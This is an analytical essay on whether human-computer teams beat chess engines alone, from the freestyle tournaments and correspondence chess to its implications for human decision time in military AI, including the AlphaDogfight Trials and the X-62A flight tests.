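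Even the longer limit didn't keep engines out for long. According to *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007), about half of the 112 entrants in the sixth event let their engines play automatically. Five of the ten finalists had also entered as engines. Since engines made up about the same share of finalists as of entrants, having a person at the board gave no visible advantage in qualifying. Mission Control, a copy of Rybka running on 32 processors, took first place with 6½ out of 8.

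In the final, though, Mission Control scored only 4 out of 9 and came sixth. Vvarkey had also done worse in the final a year earlier. It scored 7½ out of 8 in the main tournament, but its total on the 2007 rating list implies that it scored about 3 out of 7 in the final.

Nickel attributed the difference to preparation. In the open stage, players learned their pairings shortly before each round and often didn't know who or what was behind an opponent's name. Nickel played Mission Control there without knowing whether it was an engine or a centaur. The finals were small round-robins with a schedule known in advance, so a team had days to study an engine's earlier games and look for an opening it handled badly.

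Mission Control lost its first game in the final this way. The English team Flyingfatman chose a sharp, fashionable opening, then played a relatively new move that wasn't in the engine's book of prepared openings. The engine kept moving quickly when it needed more time to calculate. Three moves later, Flyingfatman set up an attack that depended on a queen sacrifice about six moves later. Mission Control's search found the sacrifice too late, and it resigned on move 26. When Rentner2 tried the same opening against it six rounds later, Mission Control chose a different defence and drew.

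The final also shows how hard it can be to separate teams from engines. Flyingfatman had let its engine play alone for the first six rounds of the main tournament. Klosterfrau, run by the international master Dennis Breder, tied for second in the final, half a point behind the winner. Nickel credited the strong opening book for this result. A count of teams near the top of the table would include Klosterfrau, although Breder was involved as a centaur in only two of its nine games.

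### Did teams play better moves?

Tournament places depend on pairings, prepared openings and luck. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan examined the moves instead, using the engine Stockfish 4 to compare 850 performances from all eight freestyle events with 849 by engines from the same years.

Regan mainly measured how often players chose the same move as Stockfish, and their average error. Average error is how much worse their moves were than Stockfish's choices, as evaluated by Stockfish. Freestyle was far ahead on matching Stockfish's moves, with 8 of the top 10 performances, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. An even contest would have given it about half of each. On average error, freestyle had slightly less than an even share of the top performances.

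The second result is probably a little unfair to freestyle, because most of the engines with the lowest errors had more time per move. They played in a series of long test matches that gave each side two hours for its first 40 moves. That is three minutes a move, compared with about 75 seconds in a 60-move freestyle game.

The first result may overstate how well the teams played. A team that compares several engines and plays the move they agree on is likely to match another engine's choice too, even when that move isn't the best. Teams may also have preferred positions with fewer reasonable moves, where agreement is easier. And Regan's freestyle group covers whole tournaments, so it includes the many engines that played unattended. His study supports the view that freestyle games were of very high quality, but it doesn't show how much of that quality came from the people.

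### The 2014 Freestyle Battle

The most useful comparison comes from the Freestyle Battle, which began on the InfinityChess server in February 2014, six years after the main series ended. It had 30 invited entrants and 29 rounds, with a time limit of 90 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. Before each round, entrants could choose to play as a centaur or let an engine play for them. Sixteen always played as centaurs, two always used engines, and the rest switched between the two. Several normally played as centaurs but used an engine when they had other plans that evening.

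Nickel (2014) reported in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that after 18 rounds, centaurs led engines 53½ to 42½ in the 96 games between them, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses.

These totals, 53 to 42, are points and are easy to mistake for games won. Teams won a quarter of the games. Most games were draws, and teams won 65 percent of the 37 that weren't.

To turn the score into a rating difference, take the teams' share of the points:

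s = (24 + 59/2) / 96 = 53.5 / 96 ≈ 0.557

Then turn the Elo formula around:

D = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)) = 400 × log₁₀(0.557 / 0.443) ≈ 40

The teams played about 40 rating points better than the engines, but that estimate is rough because it comes from only 96 games. Individual game results had a standard deviation of about 0.305 points, so the standard error of the average score is 0.305/√96, or about 0.031. A 95 percent range runs roughly two standard errors either way, from 0.496 to 0.618, or about −3 to 84 rating points. The teams were probably a little better, but these games alone can't rule out that the two sides were equal.

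The calculation treats the games as independent, but the same entrants played many of them, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

The teams would have needed about 67 points from the 96 games to match the 70 percent that Defense News (2015) quoted from Work's London speech, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 147 points. They scored nearly 14 points fewer. The tournament took place the year before the speech and allowed more thinking time than most of the earlier ones.

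The centaurs also had a small advantage in the draw for colours. They had White, which moves first and has more influence over the opening, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored about 65 percent with White and 44 percent with Black, and 20 of their 24 wins came with White. If they had played each colour equally often and scored at the same rates, their total would have been about 54.4 percent, a lead of about 31 rating points. Nickel concluded that the centaurs' advantage lay mainly in exploiting a good opening and almost disappeared when they didn't get one.

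The teams' results also depended on which engine they played. Half of the 96 games were against Stockfish, which won 8, lost 14 and drew 26. Houdini 4 lost 5 of its 13 games and won none. Another 30 games were against Cryptic, a private engine running on powerful machines with 16 or 20 processor cores per chip. Each side won 4 of those games, and 22 were drawn. Against all the other engines, teams scored 58 percent, a lead of about 58 rating points. The samples are small, but they suggest that a well-equipped engine had already caught up with the average team.

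"Pure engine" is also a slightly misleading name, because each engine played from an opening book its owner had prepared. The 2014 score compares people who helped before and during the game with people who helped only before it, so it doesn't measure the whole human contribution.

The tournament ended in April. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) lists Anson Williams's team, Intagrand, first with 20½ points out of 29, a point ahead of Maximus. The final table gives each entrant's total without separating centaur games from engine games, so it can't be used to update the 18-round comparison. Intagrand's score of 71 percent is close to Work's figure, but most of the team's opponents were other centaurs.

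### What people added and what it cost

Nickel, who directed the 2014 tournament and had played in many earlier ones, listed the reasons centaurs and engines beat each other. His list is more specific than "human strategy and machine tactics".

Some of the human advantages came from choosing the direction of the game. Centaurs were better at picking promising plans for the middlegame and endgame, and they often chose these plans in the opening. If they knew which engine they were facing, they could aim for positions it was known to misjudge.

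Other advantages came from managing the analysis. A person could decide which moves deserved more time, compare engines that disagreed, and choose between moves that an engine rated equal. Several helpers could divide the work, as Stephen and Cramton had done, and use more than one computer. The benefit of extra computers is partly due to hardware, so if a team wins because it has two PCs and its opponent has one, the result doesn't show that human judgement helped.

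A mistake in one ninth-round game shows how the process could work. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, had a winning queen check available. Several of the engines he could have consulted rated it as no better than a draw, because it depended on a rook sacrifice that led to a win only about ten moves later. After three and a half minutes, he trusted the engines and went into a drawn endgame.

In tests on the same computer afterwards, Stockfish took three minutes to find the check and Rybka took five. Houdini took 80 minutes to rate the check as even very slightly better for Black. But once somebody entered the check and the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute. Someone who suspected the check was worth trying could have found the win quickly without being able to calculate it. Günes's opponent had noticed the move in his own analysis while he waited.

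This is what Kasparov meant by coaching, and it explains how a weak player could be useful. The player needs enough judgement to know what to have the engine analyse and when to distrust an evaluation of zero. In this game the human could have corrected the engine but deferred to it.

Nickel's list of disadvantages is almost as long. Operating several engines takes time, and coordinating a group of helpers takes more. An engine playing alone answers instantly while it is still in its opening book, so it gains 15 seconds on its clock with every move. It also analyses throughout its opponent's turn and can reply at once if it has predicted the move. Because nobody interrupts its search, it sometimes finds a key move that a team has underestimated or overlooked.

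People also make mistakes that have nothing to do with chess. Juan Molina, who played in the 2014 event as Ozymandias, listed 15 games that one side had spoiled by blundering, out of the 435 in the full schedule (*Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, 2014). In seven of them, a player entered the wrong move, for example by putting a queen on the wrong square with a slip of the mouse. In another, a player short of time resigned a slightly worse position because he assumed he had blundered.

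Engines also failed, and Molina's list includes two games with engine bugs. But a stronger engine leaves fewer bad moves for a person to correct, and it doesn't prevent mouse slips.

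## Why did chess engines outgrow their human partners?

Engines came to make so few mistakes that people had very little left to correct, while people kept making mistakes. In freestyle games lasting a few hours, human-engine teams probably had an advantage over engines alone from 2005 until about 2014, but it was gone by 2017. When players had days to think about each move, they could still improve on engines until about 2017. Since then, nearly all top-level games at this slower pace have ended in draws, so any remaining human contribution is very hard to see.

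### The override condition

A person improves on a machine's decisions only if the errors they correct outweigh the good choices they spoil and the time they use up. This is the override condition. Leaving time aside for a moment, suppose an engine errs on a share e of its moves. Its human partner corrects a share c of those errors, but also replaces a share f of the good moves with worse ones. The net gain in good moves is:

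gain = ec − (1 − e)f

As an illustration, suppose a human partner catches half of the engine's errors (c = 0.5) and spoils one in fifty of its good moves (f = 0.02). If the engine errs on 10 percent of its moves, the partner's net gain per move is 0.050 − 0.018 = +0.032, or about two extra good moves in a 60-move game. If the engine errs on only 1 percent, the gain from an equally skilled partner is 0.005 − 0.0198 = −0.015, and the team plays about one more bad move per game than the engine would alone. The partner breaks even when the engine's error rate, e, equals f/(c + f), or about 0.038.

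The partner could respond by interfering less. At e = 0.01, they would have to spoil fewer than about one good move in 200 to be of any use. But a partner who defers that often will also let more errors through, so c falls along with f. As engines improve, c probably falls anyway, because the remaining errors are the hardest to see. The formula also counts every error equally, although rescuing one lost game may be worth a dozen slight inaccuracies.

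It is easy to confuse this with the question of whether the engine helps the person. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, separate the two. If P is performance, H the human and A the machine, then:

augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Zackary Stephen, who had a rating below 1400, beat grandmasters with an engine's help. That is an enormous augmentation, but the Pentagon's argument needs synergy, which means that the team has to perform better than either member would alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi call the human partner of a much stronger machine an "asymmetric error channel" because the human has few chances to improve a move and many chances to spoil one.

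### From faster search to neural networks

The best chess program had a rating of about 1600 in 1970 and almost 3600 in 2022, according to *The 2022 World Computer Chess Championships*. After Deep Blue's win in 1997, hobbyists and commercial programmers took over from academics. They wrote mostly for ordinary computers, so their gains had to come from better search and chess knowledge. Their programs soon passed Deep Blue anyway. A strong grandmaster seems to have last beaten a top program in a serious game in 2005, the year of the first big freestyle tournament.

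These engines still relied on evaluation rules that people had written, so a human partner could hope to help with evaluation. AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind announced in December 2017, started with only the rules of chess and learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. Its neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, and a search then explored the suggestions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero "convincingly defeated a world-champion program" in chess, shogi and Go.

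*A New Useless Class?* (Collins, 2018) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's account of AlphaZero's match against Stockfish 8. After four hours of learning, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. That is 64 percent of the points, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points. Wolff Morrow, one of the top ten correspondence players in the United States, said in *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018) that the match looked like "a spun tale with a stacked deck". He doubted that AlphaZero would reach the semifinals of a proper engine tournament.

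Morrow also wrongly doubted that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same idea, could catch up with the knowledge in correspondence databases. By 2022 Leela was tying for first place at the world computer championship with a single move in its opening book. Stockfish had added a small neural network to its evaluation in 2020 while keeping its very fast search, so the leading engines of both kinds now used trained evaluations.

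An engine that has learned for itself which positions are promising needs much less strategic guidance from a human. This undermines Kasparov's explanation for the centaurs' success, in which the human supplied strategy and the machine supplied tactics.

Engines still make mistakes, some of them bizarre. In one of the 2022 events, the engine Ginkgo missed a checkmate in one move, which astonished the programmers on both sides. Any human partner would have spotted it. But Ginkgo was winning so easily that its opponent resigned after the move it played instead, so the correction would not have changed the result. Ginkgo, Leela and Komodo Dragon, the three strongest entrants, drew every game against one another in all three of that year's championships.

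TechSpot puts the current Stockfish's rating at about 3653, nearly 800 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak. Nobody disputes that Stockfish would win a match between them. The Elo formula would give Carlsen about one point in a hundred games, though this shouldn't be taken literally because engine ratings come from games against other engines.

### Two grandmasters and an old engine

In the summer of 2014 Tyson Mao, a chess enthusiast in California, arranged a test of whether his 2008 MacBook could compete with modern engines if a grandmaster helped it. Daniel Naroditsky played first, in July, using the 2008 version of Rybka, rated about 3050, against Stockfish 5, rated 3290. Each side had 45 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Naroditsky wrote in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* that he was pessimistic about winning but "practically sure" that he and Rybka would be hard to beat. They drew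 one game and lost three.

Hikaru Nakamura, then the fifth-best player in the world, played four games against Stockfish in August, two with Rybka's help and two without it but with an extra pawn. Klein reports in *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* that he drew one game and lost the other in each pair. Stockfish had no opening book or endgame database, but it ran on a much faster computer.

The match is a poor test of synergy because Nakamura and Naroditsky had a weaker engine than their opponent, but the ratings allow a rough check. Rybka was rated 240 points lower, so on its own it should have scored about 20 percent, or about 1.2 points from the six assisted games. With a grandmaster's help, it scored 1. Six games are far too few to prove anything, but they show no sign that the grandmasters added much.

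The 2014 results do count against two of the stronger claims about centaurs. Jason Matheny said a year later that a mediocre player with a mediocre computer could beat any machine, but in 2014 one of the best players alive couldn't beat one with a computer that had been excellent six years earlier. Kasparov had explained Hydra's 2005 failure by saying it was no match for a strong human with a relatively weak laptop, but by 2014 that combination was losing.

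Nakamura's assisted loss also shows how a partnership can go wrong. He had blocked the position so thoroughly that Stockfish seemed unable to break through. On move 115 he pushed a pawn near his own king because Rybka's analysis suggested White was preparing an attack. This left holes around the king, and he resigned on move 147. Klein thought Nakamura had no need to open the position. Nakamura's mistake was deferring to an engine that could not judge the position well, and he might have drawn if he had trusted his own judgement.

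### Freestyle chess in 2017

In May 2017, Kasparov told Tyler Cowen he was still confident that a centaur with the right operator could outperform the top machines. That month, an engine called Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best centaur came third.

The fullest figures come from *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a computer-chess forum discussion by Ozymandias and Steamhammer. Ozymandias, who took part in the event, posted a table of everyone's results after about 20 rounds. He checked which games people had played as centaurs, because the official labels contained errors, and overruled results that came from disconnections or mouse slips. Zor and another engine led with 11½ points out of 20, and two centaurs followed with 11. Their estimated ratings were within 12 points of each other.

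Across the whole table, centaurs scored 209½ points from 425 games, or 49.3 percent, which is three points short of an even score. Games between two centaurs always split the points evenly, so the shortfall must have come from games against engines. Two weak centaur entries account for more than all of this small deficit. The pairing system also pushes everyone towards 50 percent by matching players with similar scores. Still, if centaurs had kept even their modest lead of 2014, some trace of it should have shown up in more than 400 games.

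Ozymandias's corrections also favor the centaurs a little. He counted most mouse slips as draws to find each player's "real" performance, but mouse slips are a disadvantage of having a person at the board.

### Correspondence chess

If people mainly need time, they should last longest in correspondence chess. Players send their moves over a server and typically get 50 days for every ten moves. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, so all serious competitors are centaurs.

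For years the human contribution mattered. Leonardo Ljubicic won the 28th world championship final with four wins, twelve draws and no losses, according to The Washington Times (2016). In *Better than an engine* (Fischer, 2016), he explained that people contribute by choosing the opening and steering the engine towards positions it evaluates well. "Today's engines are very strong but they still misjudge positions," he said. In one decisive game he aimed from the first move for a position he judged by eye to be very good for him. The engines of the time missed White's main threat in that position because it was too deep for their search.

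Ljubicic, whose ordinary rating was about 2200, didn't think he could judge between the suggestions of several engines rated above 3300. He recommended getting to know one or two engines very well, as ZackS had done, and following their analysis as it developed instead of leaving them to run alone for hours.

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final in 2022, saw this kind of contribution disappear. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he describes a 2017 win in which he prepared a twelfth move that both people and engines had overlooked. The move seemed to lose a piece, and its point became clear only after a bishop sacrifice four moves later. Since neural-network engines arrived, he writes, "everything has changed". He took the world title with just two wins, one of them due to an opponent's clerical error.

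Edwards's best attempt at a third win shows how little room was left. Against Sergey Osipov, he devised a four-step plan, beyond the engines' horizon, to force Black's pawns forward and then break through with his rooks. Getting one pawn to advance took 37 moves. The next step also worked in theory, but it needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50 such moves, so the plan wasn't enough to win.

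The next final, the 33rd championship, ran from November 2022 to August 2025, and 126 of its 136 games were draws (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The other ten were wins over Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion who died during the event. Ten players shared the title. The 34th final began in December 2024 with only 15 players because the ICCF couldn't find 17 qualified people willing to take part. Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, writes that 54 percent of its games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!"

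In many correspondence tournaments, around 98 percent of games now end in draws, according to *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025). Nickel helped organise a trial of a scoring system that gives more credit for a draw to the player who finishes with more material, in the hope of separating the competitors again.

### Useless, harmful or hidden by draws?

Some people conclude from this record that humans no longer help measurably, others that humans now do harm, and others that humans may still help but draws hide the difference.

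The 2017 figures and the trend since 2005 are good evidence that humans no longer measurably help engines in games of a few hours. The correspondence results are weaker evidence than they look, because no engines enter those tournaments alone. A draw between two centaurs could mean that neither person added anything or that both added the same amount.

There is much less evidence that humans do harm. The forum post *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) includes a widely shared prediction by the writer Gwern Branwen that humans would soon be "only a liability" in such teams. That is plausible for fast games, or for a weak player who likes to overrule the machine. Collins similarly argues that ordinary players, who were worse than chess computers long before Kasparov was, should mostly have left the computers alone. But a sensible partner can play the engine's move every time, in which case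 the only harm is lost time and the occasional mouse slip. Under the override condition, harm would come from people who keep intervening at their old rate, and by 2017 the good centaurs had presumably learned to intervene less.

Draws can hide a difference in strength. Once both sides play well enough to hold almost any position, a slightly better player gets the same half point as a slightly worse one. Suppose 98 percent of games end in draws and teams win 65 percent of the rest, as they did against engines in 2014. They would score 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.65 = 0.503 points per game, a lead of about two rating points. Detecting that lead by the usual margin of two standard errors would take about 2,200 games.

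Morrow boasted that AlphaZero "will NOT beat me in a Centaur CC game", but he didn't claim that he would win. In the same interview, he admitted that draws were becoming more common and that centaur chess wouldn't last much longer.

The Spectator notes that the Top Chess Engine Championship gets around this problem by starting its games from risky, unbalanced positions, which produce more wins and losses. A long match from such positions between human-engine teams and the same engine playing alone, with each side playing both colours, would be a far better test than any of the freestyle events. Until someone runs one, we can say that the human contribution has become too small to matter in practice, but not that it is zero.

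### Can a weaker partner still help?

Some research suggests that a weaker partner has more to offer than the tournament results imply. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, built artificial centaurs from two chess programs. Maia learned from human games to play like people, at about the level of a strong club player. Leela learned only by playing against itself. Whenever they disagreed on a move, a third program, the manager, chose between their suggestions. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish.

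In the first experiment Maia and Leela were about equally strong:

| Who chose the moves | Share of points |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35.2% |
| Maia alone | 40.0% |
| Stockfish as manager, shallowest search | 47.8% |
| Stockfish as manager, best result | 50.1% |
| Manager trained on the team's own games | 54.4% |
| Oracle | 79.9% |

Choosing between Maia's and Leela's moves at random gave a result between those of the two engines, so mixing their styles did not help by itself. The trained manager raised the team about 100 rating points above Maia alone by learning where each partner tended to be better, although it was given only the position and not the two suggested moves. Stockfish, at its deepest setting, was a worse manager, even though it would have scored 94 percent with its own moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein think it overestimated its partners because it evaluated each move as if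 a player of its own strength would continue the game. This supports Stephen and Cramton's belief that knowing your engines can matter more than being good at chess.

Teaming stopped helping when one partner was much stronger. Shoresh and Loewenstein kept Maia the same and replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions. Both kinds of manager still improved on Leela alone with the first version, but neither did with the other two.

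The oracle, however, kept finding large gains even in the most unequal teams. It played out each suggestion to the end of the game using a perfect model of the opponent, which no real player has. Its success means that the weaker partner suggested some very valuable moves, but not that anyone could have picked them out in time. The oracle also used the weaker partner sparingly, which suggests that there were few such moves. In terms of the override condition, the oracle could correct errors while spoiling almost no good moves, which a person can't do.

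These experiments involved no humans, and neither Maia nor Leela searched ahead, so even the strongest Leela was much weaker than a full engine. The results explain quite well why centaurs did better in 2005 than in 2017, but are less informative about whether anyone could help today's Stockfish.

Another possibility is that people now contribute before the game. A 2023 study of chess tournaments by Sebastian Krakowski and colleagues, discussed by Ciancarini and Pareschi, found that once players had strong engines, ordinary chess skill mattered less and skill at selecting and tuning the engines mattered more. The 2022 world computer champion, Komodo Dragon, used an opening book that Erdogan Günes had made by hand. But Leela tied with Komodo before the playoff with almost no opening book, so it isn't clear how much even this work helps.

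Few studies address this question. Ciancarini and Pareschi classified 84 chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and found only seven that examined whether humans and machines complement each other. None of the seven involved a large language model.

### When did teams have the advantage?

The evidence that human-engine teams had an advantage over engines alone is strongest for 2005 to 2008, when teams won most of the main freestyle events, even though engines were already leading the open stages from 2006. Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* adds a little support for a longer advantage. The teams' games from those years matched Stockfish's choices more often than engines' games did, even after he included five more years of engines, but agreement with an engine isn't the same as strength.

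By November 2013, Cowen thought human-engine teams might be losing their advantage over engines alone. In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), he wrote that the best teams had been better than engines at 90 minutes a game in about 2008, but that "2013 or 2014 may be another story". On a forum he had been reading, some experienced players thought people no longer added anything at that speed, but still did with a day per move.

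Cowen also explained that people had helped engines by telling them which lines to skip, managing their clocks and setting traps in the opening, all of which get harder as engines improve. Noticing where two engines disagree remains useful for longer, but the person has to look deeper to find a serious disagreement. It also gets harder to know which engine is right once neither has obvious weaknesses.

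The Freestyle Battle of 2014 fits his timing, because the teams' lead was small enough to have been luck. Opinion was still divided that August, when only a small majority in a Chess.com poll expected Stockfish to beat Nakamura. The advantage in freestyle chess therefore lasted at least three years and probably about nine, and after twelve years it was gone. In correspondence chess it lasted until neural-network engines became widely available, sometime between 2017 and 2022.

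The 2015 speeches came at the end of the period, or just after it. Robert Work's account of the 2005 tournament described a past event, so later engines couldn't make it false. His April claim that a human and a machine together always win had never been true. Paul Scharre's statement in November that human-machine teams "are the best in chess" was perhaps still true by a narrow margin, but nobody had good evidence for it. In the book that Work used as his source for the example, Cowen had raised the possibility that engines would soon need no help, and he repeated the warning on his blog 17 months before Work spoke at Carlisle.

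## Is there time for a human decision in combat?

In missile defence and close air combat, a person usually has too little time to consult a machine and then choose, as freestyle chess players did. Robert Work accepted this for missile and cyber defence, where he wanted machines to act at once. Artillery targeting can allow a few minutes, which is closer to the time for a freestyle move, and campaign planning allows much longer. People can still set a machine's task and limits before a fight, but a freestyle entrant who did only that counted as an engine, not a centaur.

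### Chess clocks and combat clocks

Most of the main freestyle events allowed about 75 seconds a move in a 60-move game, and the 2014 Freestyle Battle allowed about 105. Teams spent some of that time running their engines, and the time wasn't always enough. In 2014, Erdogan Günes thought for three and a half minutes and still missed his winning check.

Chess players can save time on easy moves for hard ones, and the position doesn't change while they think. In combat the enemy keeps moving, so a good decision may come too late.

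Missiles leave very little time for a human decision. In November 2015 Work talked about missiles "screaming in at you at Mach 6", Breaking Defense reported. Mach 6 is roughly two kilometres a second, so such a missile would travel about 150 kilometres during an average freestyle move. Defenders who detect it 100 kilometres away have about 50 seconds before it arrives, and their interceptor needs part of that time to reach it.

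Electronic warfare used to be much slower. In December 2015 Work said that when an EA-18, a Navy jamming aircraft, met an unfamiliar signal, the crew flew home, specialists reproduced the signal, and a response came "maybe some time down the road". He expected learning machines to find a response during the same mission. He mentioned two programmes with this aim at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military.

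A dogfight, or close-range air combat, can be over in a couple of minutes. Pressman (2020), in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*, reported that an AI beat a human pilot in all five rounds of a simulated contest "in under two minutes". In two minutes, a pair of freestyle players typically make fewer than two moves between them.

The pace of artillery targeting is closer to that of freestyle chess. Work said that Ukrainian commanders had come under concentrated artillery fire within minutes of using their radios. A few minutes may be enough for an officer to examine and reject a machine's proposed target. The people under threat have the same few minutes to realise the danger and move.

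Unlike a chess player, who has only one position to think about, an officer may have to deal with many targets at once. *Accelerating Decision-Making Through Human-Machine Teaming*, a prize-winning 2024 Air Force essay by Palmer, describes how, in American air defence, one authority identifies a suspicious drone, another commits a weapon or aircraft against it, and a third approves the attack. Palmer thinks this works well enough for one drone, but that an enemy could overwhelm it by sending several to different places. If each drone needs 30 seconds of an officer's attention and 20 arrive within five minutes, the officer can deal with only ten of them in that time.

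Campaign planning is much less rushed. Phillips-Levine and colleagues refer to "broader timelines" without giving a figure, but their example shows how an analyst could use the time. An AI detects that several state-controlled oil companies plan to shut refineries during the same period and that tankers are loading late. It infers that the country is preparing economic blackmail. An analyst can then ask what kinds of delay the AI found, how unusual they are, and whether something else explains them. This is much like coaching a chess engine, and the analyst should have far more than 75 seconds.

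### What waiting costs

In chess, the override condition mostly came down to whether a partner corrected more errors than they introduced. In combat it also has to include decisions that come too late because the machine waited for a person. Let p be the share of decisions that this delay makes useless. As before, e is the machine's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the person corrects, and f is the share of its good decisions that the person spoils. The net gain from having the person involved is:

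gain = (1 − p) × [(1 − e)(1 − f) + ec] − (1 − e)

The part in square brackets is the share of decisions the team would get right with unlimited time. The last term is the share the machine alone would get right.

In the earlier example, the machine errs on 10 percent of its decisions, and its partner catches half the errors but spoils one good decision in fifty. Without any delay, the team gets 93.2 percent right and the machine alone gets 90 percent. The team's advantage disappears when p, the share of its decisions that come too late, reaches 0.032/0.932, or about 0.034. If more than about one decision in 29 comes too late, the machine would do better alone, even though the partner improves its judgement.

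The more often the machine errs, the longer it is worth waiting for a human decision. If the machine errs on 30 percent of its decisions, the same human partner is still useful until about one decision in six comes too late.

To turn these shares into seconds, suppose the last useful moment for a decision is equally likely to fall anywhere in a window of a given length. A 5-second delay in a 50-second window would then make a tenth of decisions too late. The table shows how long the person can take before their net contribution turns negative:

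| Length of window | Machine errs on 10% of decisions | Machine errs on 30% of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | 1.7 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 49 seconds |
| 1 hour | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 day | 49 minutes | 3.9 hours |

The error rates are invented, so these numbers aren't estimates for any real weapon. They overstate the human partner's value in one respect, because the formula uses the same share of errors caught however little time the person takes. Someone who glances at a radar track for two seconds will probably miss errors that they would have caught in two minutes. On the other hand, the formula leaves out any new information that might arrive during the wait.

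In freestyle chess, p was close to zero. A slow decision normally left a team with less time for later moves, but the move still counted.

### Work's exception for machine-speed defence

In his December 2015 speech, Work separated the fastest decisions from the collaboration he illustrated with chess, and put missile and cyber defence under learning machines. He said Israel's Iron Dome "essentially takes over", and that a person working at human speed couldn't fight off a determined cyber attack. A month earlier, he had included electronic warfare and attacks on satellites among the problems a machine had to solve "right away".

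Work's analogy never covered all combat, so the fact that people can't react to a Mach 6 missile doesn't refute it, though it does count against Paul Scharre's broader claim.

Work also insisted that only people should decide to use lethal force. His exception is compatible with this rule as long as machines are only shooting down missiles or blocking hackers, because these actions don't normally kill anyone. But the exception depends on speed, and Work said the time available for air defence was steadily shrinking. He expected hypersonic and directed-energy weapons to make war even faster. If decisions about attacking crewed aircraft also have to be made too quickly for people, the exception will conflict with the rule.

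In 2015, he didn't expect this to happen soon in air combat. He cited Paul Kaminski, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, who thought an unmanned fighter was still a long way off.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Less than five years later, an AI beat an experienced fighter pilot in a simulator. DARPA had set up the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether AI could learn to dogfight, before starting a larger programme on pilots' trust in AI. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest, which was run by their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. Eight teams, ranging from small companies to the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, had less than a year to develop their programs.

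*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) gives the Lockheed Martin team's account of the rules. Each AI flew a simulated F-16 and could adjust its controls 50 times a second. It did damage by keeping its opponent within a narrow cone in front of its own nose, at a range of 500 to 3,000 feet, and did more damage at closer range. An aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet lost, and a fight that lasted five minutes was a draw.

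Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final in August 2020. Its AI then fought "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course for F-16 pilots, who flew with a virtual-reality headset. The AI won all five fights, mostly with quick kills as the two aircraft met. In the last one, Banger survived the early passes by manoeuvring aggressively before losing. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin's AI also beat a graduate of the course 5–0.

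The simulation was much easier than real combat. Each AI received its opponent's position, speed, orientation and remaining health without sensor errors, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. Banger's headset was supposed to provide matching information so that the AI wouldn't win simply by knowing more, but the pilot had to read and interpret a display during the fight. The scoring also rewarded very precise aim. In Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020), Justin Mock, a DARPA commentator, credited the AI with "superhuman aiming ability" but said the trials weren't definitive.

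The match with Banger resembles Kasparov's match with Deep Blue more than a freestyle tournament, because nobody flew as part of a human-machine team. It can't show whether Banger and Heron's AI together would have beaten the AI alone, though it's hard to see how Banger could have improved the AI's aim in such a short gunfight. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the programme manager, Dan Javorsek, described an AI that handles the dogfight while the pilot supervises several aircraft as a "battle manager". The pilot would then make slower decisions, where there might be time to help.

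### Flight tests on the X-62A

The next step was to try AI on the X-62A VISTA, an experimental version of the F-16 that carries safety pilots. AI agents flew it in 12 tests in December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). In 2023, the X-62A fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed, an aircraft covers that distance in about 1.1 seconds.

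The safety pilots could switch off the AI at any time, but they never had to during the dogfights. Kohler's account is evidence that the AI could fly safely at close quarters, but he gives no score, so it doesn't show whether the AI could beat a good pilot in a real aircraft. The team made more than 100,000 changes to lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. People were still contributing a great deal, but much of that work must have happened between flights.

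The 2026 tests went beyond dogfighting. In February, Lockheed Martin announced that an AI on the X-62A had evaded a simulated missile (AIAA, *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI*, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) describes tests in April in which an AI intercepted a real T-38 jet 27 times over eight flights. The AI tracked the T-38 with a live infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data. This partly answers the objection that AI pilots depend on perfect information.

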